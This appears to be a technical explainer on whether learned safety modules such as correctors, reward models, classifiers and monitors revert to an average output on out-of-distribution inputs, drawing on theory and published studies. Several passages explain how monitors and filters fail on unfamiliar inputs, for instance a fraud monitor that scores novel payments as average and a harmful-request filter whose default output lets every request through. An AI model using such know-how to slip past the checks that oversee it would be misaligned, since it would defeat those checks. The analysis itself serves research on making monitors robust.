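# Do learned safety modules fall back to the average on inputs far from their training data?

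## What squared error asks a model to predict, and why it is silent far from the data

Learned safety modules are machine-learning models that engineers add to a larger system to correct, score or monitor it. Four kinds are common. A *corrector* adjusts the output or action of another system. Lane-keeping software that adds a small turn to the steering when a car drifts is an everyday example, if a trained model sets the size of the turn. A *reward model* scores responses, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot or to choose the best of several draft answers. A *classifier* sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter does with email. A *monitor* scores the activity of another system and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Banks use monitors to catch fraud in card payments.

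Developers fit all of these to a limited set of examples, and sooner or later each module receives an input unlike any of them. One common expectation is that it then returns something bland, close to the average of its training labels. Another is that it returns something extreme, with great confidence. The difference matters in practice. A steering corrector that fades to its average correction, which is probably close to zero, leaves the car about as well off as it was without help, while one that produces a huge correction can put the car in a ditch. (Bland does not mean safe, though. A fraud monitor that gives every strange payment its average score will never raise an alarm about one.)

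Squared error, the usual loss for numerical predictions, penalizes a prediction by the square of its distance from the true value. Large misses are penalized heavily, so a model that doesn't know the answer does best by predicting something in the middle. People who expect models to fall back to the average often argue from this. The argument is reasonable for inputs with plenty of data, but it fails far from the data because squared error places no constraint on the model there.

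### Near and far inputs

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one unlike the inputs in the training set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs. A fox or a house is OOD for it, and so is a dog of a breed missing from the training set. Near OOD inputs are similar enough to the training data that a detector easily mistakes them for familiar ones, while far OOD inputs are different enough to be easy to spot. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives a standard example of each. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), images from CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred categories) are near OOD. For a model trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), images from CIFAR-10 are far OOD.

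Researchers usually label datasets as near or far by convention. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead measures the distance between datasets, using the internal features of an image-and-text model, and sorts them into near, middle and far. A collection of house-number photographs fell in the middle group for models trained on the CIFAR sets and in the far group for models trained on TinyImageNet. So how far away an input is depends on which training set it is compared with.

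Here, "far" means that the training data provide almost no information about the right output. A *novelty detector*, a separate module that judges whether an input resembles the training data, can easily spot far inputs. A corrector without a novelty detector computes a correction for a far input as it would for any other.

### The minimizer of squared error

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the true value that the model should predict, and $f(X)$ the prediction. Start with a single input $x$ that many cases share. Their outcomes may differ, because the input does not record everything that matters. Write $m$ for the average outcome among these cases, the *conditional expectation* $E[Y\mid X=x]$, and let $c$ be any candidate prediction. The error splits in two:

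$$Y - c = (Y - m) + (m - c).$$

Now square both sides and average over the cases that share $x$:

$$E[(Y-c)^2\mid X=x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X=x) + 2(m-c)\,E[Y-m\mid X=x] + (m-c)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. The variance does not depend on $c$, so we only need to minimize $(m-c)^2$. This is smallest at $c=m$, so the best prediction at $x$ is the average outcome at $x$.

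Averaging over all inputs gives the version for a whole model, with $m(X)$ for the conditional expectation at each input:

$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)] + E[(m(X)-f(X))^2].$$

Chen (2026), in *The conditional-mean barrier*, proves the result in this form and notes that it requires neither a linear relationship nor Gaussian noise. The first term on the right is the lowest error any model can achieve. A larger network can shrink the second term, even to zero, but not the first.

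Suppose next that the model must ignore its input and give one answer to everything. The same algebra applies with the overall average in place of $m$, and the best single answer is the mean training label. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call the generalization of this the *optimal constant solution*: for a loss $L$ and training labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$, it is the constant $c$ that minimizes

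$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i).$$

Other losses have other constants. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the training set and the constant prediction gives it probability $q_k$, the average loss is $-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$, which is smallest when every $q_k$ equals $p_k$. A Gaussian likelihood loss applies to models that output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and averages $\log\sigma^2 + (y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$. The best constant $\mu$ is again the mean label. With that in place the average becomes $\log\sigma^2 + V/\sigma^2$, where $V$ is the variance of the labels, and setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma^2=V$. (The appendix by Kang and colleagues prints $V$ as the formula for $\sigma$ itself, a small slip.)

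| Training loss | Best prediction at input $x$ | Best constant |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean outcome at $x$ | Mean label |
| Absolute error | Median outcome at $x$ | Median label |
| Cross-entropy | Class probabilities at $x$ | Class shares in the training set |
| Gaussian likelihood | Mean and variance at $x$ | Mean and variance of all labels |

The last column depends on how the developers put the training set together, which matters for safety. If 5% of the requests in a harmful-request classifier's training set are harmful, its optimal constant solution is a 5% probability of harm. With an alarm threshold of 50%, that output lets every request through. If the developers had balanced the training set half and half, the constant would be 50%, right at the threshold, even though the requests the classifier receives in deployment would be the same.

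A module's *default output* is what it returns when its input carries no signal it has learned to use. The optimal constant solution is one candidate. *Reversion* means that a model's outputs move toward that constant as inputs become more OOD. Nothing so far shows that reversion happens. The derivation does imply two other effects that involve averages, and people regularly mistake them for evidence of reversion.

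### Shrinkage

Suppose $X$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and $Y$ equals $X$ plus independent Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The best prediction of $Y$ given $X = x$ is $x$. Among cases where $Y = 3$, $X$ and the noise each contribute half on average, because they have the same distribution. The average $X$ in these cases is therefore 1.5, and so is the average prediction.

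Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, give the general formula for least-squares linear regression. Among cases with true outcome $y$, the average prediction is

$$\mu_Y + R^2\,(y-\mu_Y),$$

where $\mu_Y$ is the mean outcome and $R^2$ the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. In the example $R^2$ is one half. This is *regression toward the mean*, the statistical fact that a noisy extreme measurement goes with a less extreme expected true value, and it returns when somebody selects answers for their high reward scores.

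The effect appears in real predictions. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud study models that estimate household wealth in Africa from satellite images. At survey locations held out of training, the predictions were too high for poor places and too low for rich ones. Anyone who uses such predictions to evaluate an aid programme will underestimate its benefit. Pettersson and colleagues write that a true effect of 5% can show up as 2–3%.

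In the Gaussian example, the shrunken predictions are the right ones for anyone who knows $X$ and wants to guess $Y$. Among cases with $X=3$, the model predicts 3 and the outcomes average 3. The bias appears only when we sort cases by outcome, and a module in operation doesn't know the outcome. Doubling every prediction would correct the bias by bringing the average prediction for cases with $Y=3$ back up to 3, but it would also raise the mean squared error from 1 to 2, the same error as a model that always predicts 0.

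In this example, an input of $X=10$ is ten standard deviations out, and the best prediction for it is 10, which is far from the average. Shrinkage concerns cases with extreme *outcomes*, whereas reversion concerns *inputs* unlike the training set. Pettersson and colleagues explain shrinkage as a kind of hedging, in which a model trained on only one example with a wealth score of 80 pulls its prediction toward the much more common scores around 70. That is reasonable for a rare outcome among ordinary satellite images, but it gives no reason to expect a prediction of 70 for an image of the sea floor. The held-out locations could not have tested that, because they came from the same surveys as the training data.

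### Averaging of incompatible answers

The second effect occurs when the same input can have more than one correct answer. If the correct adjustment is +1 in half of the cases that share an input and −1 in the other half, the squared-error minimizer outputs their average, 0. A model that always answered +1 would be exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, for an average squared error of 2. Answering 0 is never right, but its squared error is always 1, so training favors it.

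This is a problem for a steering corrector. If the human drivers in the training data swerved left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases, their average steering goes straight at the obstacle. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, made the general point that the average of several correct target values need not be correct. He proposed a network that outputs a distribution with several peaks, from which one can be chosen.

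Chen works through the same two-branch case. If the equally likely answers are $a$ and $b$, the prediction is their midpoint and the remaining variance is $(a-b)^2/4$. More capacity does not help, because the midpoint already minimises the expected squared error. Feeding the network random numbers, in the hope that it will output +1 on some runs and −1 on others, does not help either. The random numbers are independent of which answer is correct, so any spread they cause in the output adds to the squared error, and training removes it. Predicting something other than the midpoint requires a loss that scores distributions or a more informative input. If the input recorded which side of the obstacle was clear, the average at each input would be a sensible manoeuvre.

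This corrector can output zero on a familiar scene, one with thousands of training examples, if half of them call for a correction in one direction and half call for an equal correction in the other. More data of the same kind will keep the output at zero. An engineer who saw that zero might mistake it for caution and conclude that the module had reverted to its average on a confusing scene.

### Where the training density is zero

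Shrinkage and averaging both come from the conditional expectation, and the conditional expectation governs the model only where training inputs occur. To see this, write the average loss as an integral over inputs, with $p(x)$ for the density of the training distribution:

$$\int p(x)\;E[(Y-f(x))^2\mid X=x]\;dx.$$

Wherever $p(x)=0$, the integrand is zero whatever $f(x)$ is. We could change the output of a model that fits the training data perfectly to the mean label in that region, or to a million, without changing the loss. For the same reason, the theorem that identifies $f$ with the conditional expectation determines $f$ only up to sets of inputs that have probability zero in training.

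Real training densities are seldom exactly zero, but squared error constrains a model little more where the density is tiny. If a region receives one input in a million and the model is off by 10 throughout it, the region adds 0.0001 to the average squared error. With 100,000 training examples, there is about a 90% chance that none of them comes from the region. In that case, the loss the optimizer computes, a sum over the examples, includes no error from that region.

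An input far from the training data may well have a correct answer. Kang and colleagues assume it does, since in their set-up the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. But the training loss does not distinguish that answer from the others, so which one the model predicts depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the optimizer and any penalty that the developers add.

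*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures how far apart two functions from the same class can be at a distance of up to $\delta$ from the nearest training input if they agree perfectly on the training inputs. For linear functions the largest gap is zero, provided the training inputs vary enough to fix the line. For functions whose slope never exceeds $L$ in size, it is $2L\delta$, because one function can rise at slope $L$ while the other falls at the same rate. For functions known only to be nondecreasing, the gap can be infinite. Many flexible networks have no useful limit on this gap, or one so large that it rules out very little.

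Common kinds of model make different predictions far from the training data. Suppose the truth is $y=x^3$ and the training inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2, so that the mean label is 0. At $x=5$ the true value is 125. A least-squares straight line has slope 2.4 and predicts 12. A decision tree bases each prediction on the training examples in the same part of its partition of the inputs, so beyond the data it keeps predicting its outermost value, here a little under 8. Shen and Meinshausen note that tree-based models in general give constant predictions beyond the edge of the data. In this example the constant comes from the labels near the edge and is far from the mean label, so a check only for whether the output levels off would wrongly count the tree as reverting to the mean.

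Shen and Meinshausen tested neural networks on air-quality measurements, predicting one pollutant from another. They trained only on the lowest quarter of the predictor's values, using networks of three to nine layers and ten random starts for each architecture. The networks trained with squared error agreed within the training range. Beyond it, their predictions scattered over the whole plot, and the deeper networks' predictions scattered more. The data and the loss were the same throughout, so they cannot have determined the predictions beyond that range. The test used a single input variable, so it does not rule out more orderly behaviour in networks that take images or text, where Kang and colleagues do find a drift toward the optimal constant solution.

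Their own method does better for some distance past the edge of the training range. They assume that noise disturbs the input *before* the unknown function acts on it. An example recorded at the edge may then carry an outcome that belongs slightly beyond it, so a method that fits the whole distribution of outcomes can recover part of the function there. Under the usual assumption, in which noise is added to the function's output, the training data contain no such information. The gain therefore depends on whether noise enters before the function in the case at hand.

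Penalties on large weights, which developers add to prevent overfitting, break ties between models with equal loss but do not guarantee a return to the average. In the Gaussian example above, a penalty strong enough to halve the slope from 1 to 0.5 still leaves a prediction of 5 at $X=10$ and 50 at $X=100$. The prediction keeps growing with $X$, as the outputs of some neural networks do too.

### A model that does revert

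For one well-known method, Gaussian process regression, falling back far from the data follows from algebra. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The user specifies it by choosing a prior mean, which is the best guess at each input before any data arrive, and a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, which is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Conditioning on the observations then gives a prediction and a variance at every input. Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes gives the formulas in the chapter *Regression*.

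With prior mean 0 and one noise-free observation $y_1$ at $x_1$, the prediction at a new input $x_*$ reduces to

$$\bar f(x_*) = \frac{k(x_*,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)}\;y_1.$$

The most common kernel is the squared exponential, $k(x,x')=\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs and $\ell$ is the *length-scale*, roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. If the observation is 1, the prediction is $e^{-1/2}\approx 0.61$ at a distance of one length-scale. At three length-scales it is $e^{-9/2}\approx 0.01$, so the observation has almost no effect on the prediction there.

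With more data, the prediction is a weighted sum of kernel terms, one for each training point. Large weights can carry it some way past the last observation, but the weights stay fixed as the new input moves away, and every term shrinks toward zero, so the prediction still does too.

Suppose we replace the kernel with $k(x,x')=x\,x'$, which describes straight lines through the origin with an unknown slope. To compare the two kernels, we put the single observation, again equal to 1, at $x_1=1$, set $\ell=1$ for the squared exponential, and predict at points increasingly far from $x_1$. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, from the companion formula for the variance.

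| Distance from the observation | Squared-exponential kernel | Linear kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1 ± 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 ± 0.80 | 2 ± 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 ± 0.99 | 3 ± 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 ± 1.00 | 4 ± 0 |

Both models fit the one data point perfectly. Far from that point, the first model's prediction fades to zero, and it is about as uncertain as it was before it had any data. The second model's prediction rises without limit with zero uncertainty, because a single exact observation determines the slope of a line through the origin. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of kernel controls the uncertainty outside the training domain, so even the plausible-looking error bars in the middle column come from a modelling decision.

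These error bars are still useful. A prediction of 0.01 could mean that the evidence points to a value near zero or that there is no evidence, and the user can tell which from the standard deviation of 1.00. A network trained with plain squared error outputs only the 0.01.

Far from the data, the Gaussian process falls back to its *prior mean*, a value the user chooses in advance, which may differ from the average training label. Here the prior mean is 0, but the average label is 1 because the only observation is 1. The two match only if the user makes them match, usually by subtracting the mean from all the labels before fitting, as Rasmussen and Williams do in an example that predicts the torques of a robot arm.

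This behaviour is a nuisance for physicists who need to extrapolate. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) fits a Gaussian process to fifteen noisy points between −1 and 1 from a function that adds a wave to a sloping line. Over a wider range the predictions drop to zero, although the true function continues along its slope. The work calls this mean-reversion and recommends a different mean function or a longer-range kernel for extrapolation. In *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026), Rozalén Sarmiento, Kochankovski and colleagues replace the constant prior mean with approximate physical theories, such as a standard formula for the binding energy of atomic nuclei. Far from the data their model falls back to the theory, and they report more reliable extrapolation in all three of their applications.

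This property is attractive in a safety module because the designer of a Gaussian-process corrector can choose in advance what it will do far from its training data. With a prior mean of zero and a squared-exponential kernel, the predicted correction shrinks to zero as inputs move away from the data. Whether that is the right behavior depends on how the uncorrected system behaves in those conditions.

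*Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (2013) describes Gaussian processes with the squared-exponential kernel as mere smoothing devices and designs other kernels that continue patterns beyond the data. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) judges many standard kernels poorly suited to extrapolation and estimates both the prior mean and the covariance from past examples of similar functions. Each choice leads to different behaviour far from the data, which the user can work out from the formula before giving the model any unusual inputs. Neural networks have no such formula, so experiments are needed to find the default output that results from their architecture and training.

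## Image and text networks that drift toward a constant answer

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported that image classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. This seemed at odds with the common view that networks are both wrong and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues argue that the finding is one case of a wider pattern. They hypothesize that as inputs become less like the training data, networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images or text, tend to revert to the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, that output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. Confidence therefore usually falls, because one class rarely makes up most of the data. For a network that predicts age from a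 photograph, the guesses move toward the average age in the training data.

Kang and colleagues first show the pattern on two small image sets. They trained networks on upright handwritten digits and tested them on sixes rotated by increasing angles. They also trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on cars with increasing noise. In both cases the average prediction moved toward the constant. They also trained networks that output a mean and a variance, and on unfamiliar inputs the predicted variance grew, as the optimal constant solution requires. This result is evidence against a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs make all of a network's raw outputs small. That would explain the classifier results, since raw outputs near zero give every class about the same probability, but it would also make the predicted variance shrink.

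### Eight datasets and three losses

The main experiments use eight training sets, each with at least one shifted test set.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same categories with synthetic corruption of varying strength | ResNet-20 |
| ImageNet photographs (200 categories) | Sketches, and renditions in other styles | ResNet-50 |
| Product photographs of office and home objects | Other photographs, clip art and art of the same objects | ResNet-50 |
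| Living things (17 categories) | The same categories, different subcategories | ResNet-18 |
| Non-living things (26 categories) | The same categories, different subcategories | ResNet-18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| Skin images | Patients from other countries | ResNet-34 |
| Photographs of faces | Blurred faces | VGG-style |

The ResNet and VGG networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters all over an image. DistilBERT is a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For categorical labels, Kang and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers with cross-entropy and other networks to predict rewards with squared error. For numerical labels, they used the Gaussian likelihood loss.

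The *OOD score* measures how out-of-distribution (OOD) a test set is, using a simple classifier trained to distinguish it from the training set. The score is the average probability that this classifier gives to the correct answer, "test set", on test inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For images, the classifier is linear and uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. For text, it is another DistilBERT.

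The second measure is the distance between a network's predictions and the constant, averaged over the test set. This distance is the KL divergence for networks that output probability distributions, and the squared difference for networks trained with squared error. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The distance fell as the OOD score rose, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and kinds of shift.

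Kang and colleagues acknowledge limits to both measures. A high OOD score means that two sets are easy to tell apart, but the network may still do well on the second. For example, a test set containing only the snowy photographs from the training set would get a high score, although the network would do well on it. The distances are comparable only between test sets with about the same mix of labels. If everyone in a test set were close to the average age, an accurate age predictor would give answers close to the constant without any reversion.

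The distances are averages over whole test sets, so they could mask a few extreme predictions. Most of the shifted inputs also have a lot in common with the training data. For example, a sketch of a dog still has ears and a muzzle. Except perhaps for the heaviest corruptions, no input in the table is as far from the training data as a photograph of a house would be for a classifier of cats and dogs.

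The evidence for text is weaker than it looks. It comes from one dataset, and Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews from the new users to make the shift larger. Classifiers are usually less confident on examples they get wrong, so this selection would probably move the predictions closer to the constant even if the new users wrote exactly like the old ones.

### How the signal fades

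A typical layer of a network multiplies its input $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a fixed vector $b$ of *biases*, and applies a simple nonlinear function. After training, $W$ often strongly amplifies inputs along only a few directions. For example, if a layer computes $3\phi_1 + 0\,\phi_2 + 0.5$, the input $(1,0)$ gives 3.5, while $(0,1)$, which has the same length, gives only the bias, 0.5.

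Kang and colleagues propose that the features of out-of-distribution inputs line up less well with a network's weights, so each layer passes on a weaker signal and the biases largely determine the output. Because the biases are the same for every input, the outputs become similar.

They tested each step on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. As rotation or noise increased, the length of $W\phi$ in the later layers fell relative to its length on training inputs, with larger drops in deeper layers. The share of the features that lay within the main directions of the weight matrix also fell.

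The biases alone may not produce the optimal constant solution. For example, if the label is always $2\phi$, with $\phi$ spread evenly between 1 and 3, a linear layer with a bias of zero can fit the data perfectly. If the signal disappeared, this layer would output 0, but the mean label is 4. Kang and colleagues therefore computed what their networks output when the signal entering one of the last layers is zero. The output was close to the optimal constant solution for both cross-entropy and squared error. They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with and without *layer normalization*, which rescales each layer's values to a fixed mean and spread.

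They also prove part of this for a simplified case. The networks are deep, have no biases, and use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. They sort inputs of length at most 1 into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Such networks are *homogeneous*, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. The networks are trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$.

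This kind of training favors small weights, which in deep, wide networks pushes each weight matrix toward rank one, so that it responds to a single critical direction. Kang and colleagues prove that a network that fits enough training data well must have features with a large norm, on average, on training inputs. They also prove that if an OOD input's features at any one layer have only a small component $\varepsilon$ along the critical direction, the output is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ plus a term that depends on the depth. That term includes an unspecified constant, so the theorem doesn't determine how small the output becomes.

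Kang and colleagues only hypothesize that OOD features miss the critical direction. They find this plausible because training never optimizes the network on such inputs. They show that a bias added to the output is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, but this gives the optimal constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. With 90% of the labels at −1, the best constant for the exponential loss is about −1.1, but the bias would be 0 if the examples nearest the boundary were half +1 and half −1.

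The drift toward a constant answer also depends on limiting the length of the input vectors. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so an input that is far from the training data because its values are huge can produce a huge output.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) study *continual learning*, in which a network learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, they treat forgotten classes as OOD. They look at the late phase of training, when the features of each class have gathered around a single point, and call a class OOD if its average feature vector is perpendicular to the space spanned by the learned classes. They therefore assume the misalignment that Kang and colleagues hypothesize, but they also checked it on CIFAR-100, where forgotten classes and classes not yet learned both had almost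 no average component in that space.

Given the misalignment, they prove that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, multiplies the average OOD feature vector by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every training step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the vector's length halves in about 69,000 steps. The average goes to zero, but the features of individual inputs remain spread around it by an amount that depends on the length of the learned classes' average feature vectors. A steering corrector with this property could output zero on average over strange scenes and still turn the wheel hard in some of them.

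### Inputs that excite learned features

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which reversion fails. In the first, they altered handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but their predictions were further from the constant and their feature vectors were longer at every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the method produces inputs that align unusually well with the weights.

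In the second case, which involves no adversary, the networks that predicted age from faces reverted toward the constant when the photographs were blurred. With more impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, their predictions instead moved away from the constant, toward higher ages. Kang and colleagues are unsure why, but they guess that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Consistent with this guess, the feature vectors got shorter with blur, which removes texture, and longer with noise, which adds it.

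If that guess is right, the OOD score is the wrong measure for predicting reversion. Both kinds of damage made the photographs less like the training set, but only one removed what the network relied on. The same could happen in a fraud monitor that has learned to treat large amounts as suspicious. A completely new type of payment might get a near-average score if it has none of the patterns the monitor uses, and an extreme score if the amount is enormous. People who can choose the inputs can exploit both effects. A fraudster would look for payments without any of the learned warning signs, while somebody who wanted to swamp the bank with false alarms would look for payments that show those signs strongly.

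Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer had proposed a similar idea in 2022, the *familiarity hypothesis*, which holds that networks detect novel objects mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports this with results from a network trained on handwritten digits. Characters from another handwriting collection, which share strokes with the digits, were harder to detect as novel than noise was. Reversion could explain the difference, since a strange character can still activate the features for a loop or a vertical stroke, whereas noise may activate none.

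### Feature length in later studies

Later research has mostly tested the mechanism, especially the claim that OOD inputs produce shorter feature vectors. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) already treats this as known for unseen images, but warns that adversarial and unrecognizable images can still activate a network's filters. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the mean, spread and maximum of most image features are higher for familiar images than for OOD ones.

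Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to text in *Breaking Free from MMI*. Their task was to find the words in a review that justify its rating on one aspect, such as the aroma of a beer. Following Kang and colleagues, they assumed that a network produces a longer internal representation when it can use more of its input, and they selected the words that made this representation longest. On four text datasets and one graph dataset, this method found the relevant parts better than standard methods that select for accurate prediction. It worked with both a recurrent network and BERT, a transformer. These results support the link between the length of the representation and usable input. But the inputs were pieces of ordinary reviews, so the experiments compared relevant words with irrelevant ones and provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of text.

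The main challenge comes from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), a study of 44 ImageNet classifiers. In a range of these models, photographs of objects outside the ImageNet categories often had *longer* features than ImageNet photographs. Noise and other simple synthetic images tended to have shorter ones. Müller and Hein think earlier studies found shorter features for OOD images in general because those studies mostly used simple networks trained for a very long time.

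This result doesn't necessarily contradict reversion, because Müller and Hein measured the features $\phi$ just before the final layer, while Kang and colleagues measured $W\phi$, the part that gets through the weights. In the two-input example above, the input $(0,10)$ is ten times as long as $(1,0)$, but the output is still only the bias. The result does undermine the idea that the signal gets steadily weaker layer by layer, because the features before the final layer are the product of all the earlier layers.

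Müller and Hein's benchmark results also provide a rough check on the outputs. One detector in their comparison rejects an image if the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold, set so that 95% of familiar images pass. With a ResNet-50, 81% of images from near OOD datasets and 66% from far ones also passed. With the most accurate model, the figures were 38% and 20%. So confidence fell further on the more distant images, as the reversion hypothesis predicts. But the drop for individual images was often small, since the ResNet-50 was more confident on two thirds of the far images than on the least confident 5% of familiar ones.

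These effects depend on architecture and training. *GEODE* (2026) notes that vision transformers apply layer normalization just before the classifier, which makes feature length nearly constant and removes the signal that length-based detectors use. Müller and Hein's measurements suggest that training matters too, because feature length varied little in one vision transformer and a lot in three others with the same architecture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that researchers seem to have unintentionally tuned many detectors to convolutional networks.

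Signals can also grow inside a transformer. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) measured how one early layer changes the length of its input vectors on two subjects from a general knowledge test, with mathematics as the near case and religion as the far one. The median ratio of output length to input length was 1.22 on mathematics and 8.49 on religion. Some values on religion were above 100, and nearly all of the layer's effect there was in a single direction. Under the mechanism of Kang and colleagues, we would expect the ratio to be smaller on religion than on mathematics.

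In a related experiment, Sharma and colleagues deleted five layers from a language model that they had fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on school mathematics questions from the general knowledge test rose from 36.7% to 44.1%, but no deletion helped on the kind of problem it had trained on. To test whether amplification was responsible, they kept one of the harmful layers and inserted a matrix that approximately undid its effect. This produced most of the gain that came from deleting that layer. The labels "near" and "far" are loose here because the same mathematics questions are the near case in one experiment and the shifted data in the other. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy and internal geometry, but didn't measure the distance between the outputs and the optimal constant solution. Their results are evidence against fading signals as a general explanation for transformers,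 but the outputs might revert for some other reason.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, try to reconcile reversion with the well-known cases in which outputs grow without limit. They expect such growth in regression networks with few inputs, no normalization and no bound on the output. Classifiers output probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and normalization keeps internal values within limits. This explains why some networks cannot diverge, but a bounded output can still be extreme, as when a classifier gives 100% to one class and is far from the classes' shares of the training data.

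Rocha and colleagues add that reversion is in some respects the more dangerous failure, because a plausible middling value raises less suspicion than an absurd one. That seems right where a person or another program checks the outputs, but the absurd value is worse where nothing checks the output before it takes effect. Even a crude check would catch a 9,000-degree correction to a steering angle, while a risk score of 4% looks ordinary.

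### Detecting a faded signal

An output that has reverted to the constant answer can look ordinary, so developers may want a novelty detector that uses the network's features directly. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that small weights in the final layer suppress features that don't help distinguish the known classes, including some that would reveal that an object is new. Their detector combines the features from before and after this suppression, and in their tests both sets contributed to its performance.

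A detector that uses a network's features can still miss OOD inputs, as Müller and Hein found with a popular method based on the *Mahalanobis distance*. This method measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, adjusting for how much the features normally vary in each direction. When Müller and Hein shrank the features of OOD images to half their length, the detector accepted every image as familiar, although we would expect a faded signal to stand out. It even accepted a feature vector of all zeros. When they doubled the length instead, the detector flagged every image as OOD.

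This explains why the method often misses plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short features. A corrector with such a detector would have the least protection on inputs whose signal has faded most, where Kang and colleagues expect the output to be closest to the constant. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length before measuring distances improved detection in 41 of the 44 models. For one of them, the share of unfamiliar objects that passed as familiar fell from 58% to 31%.

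### Choosing a cautious default

If a network's output tends toward a known constant, its developers can try to make that constant trigger a safe action. Kang and colleagues test this with *selective classification*, in which a system can name an image's class or abstain. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0.

They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each possible action, and the system took the action with the highest prediction. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so always naming the same one would be right a tenth of the time. The average reward for each class is therefore

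$$\tfrac{1}{10}(+1) + \tfrac{9}{10}(-4) = -3.5,$$

and for abstaining it is 0. These averages are the network's optimal constant solution, so a system that has reverted completely will abstain.

The predicted reward doesn't need to revert completely to change the decision. If an image belongs to a class with probability $p$, the expected reward for naming that class is $p - 4(1-p) = 5p-4$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. A prediction that starts near +1 has to move only 22% of the way to −3.5 to make abstaining the better choice.

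An ordinary classifier on the same task picks the class with the highest probability. Its training labels never include "abstain", so it still picks a class even when its output has reverted to 10% for every class. On four image datasets, Kang and colleagues found that the reward predictor abstained more often as the images became more OOD, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor earned more than the classifier as the shift grew. Its rewards also came fairly close to those of an ideal system whose confidence Kang and colleagues had adjusted using the shifted images.

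The comparison is a little unfair to the classifier, because it had no way to abstain. If the developers let it abstain whenever its highest probability fell below 80%, reversion would make it cautious too. The ideal system works much like this, but Kang and colleagues did not test a version that had to set its confidence without seeing the shifted images. So the experiment better supports giving a system a cautious option, and a rule that selects that option at the default output, than choosing squared error over cross-entropy.

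Whether the default is cautious also depends on the mix of classes in the training data. Suppose again that 5% of the training examples for a harmful-request filter are harmful, and that the filter predicts rewards for allowing a request, blocking it, or passing it to a human, with the same reward values of +1, −4 and 0. The average reward for allowing is $0.95 - 4\times 0.05 = 0.75$, which is more than the 0 for asking a human, so if the filter reverts to these averages, it allows every request.

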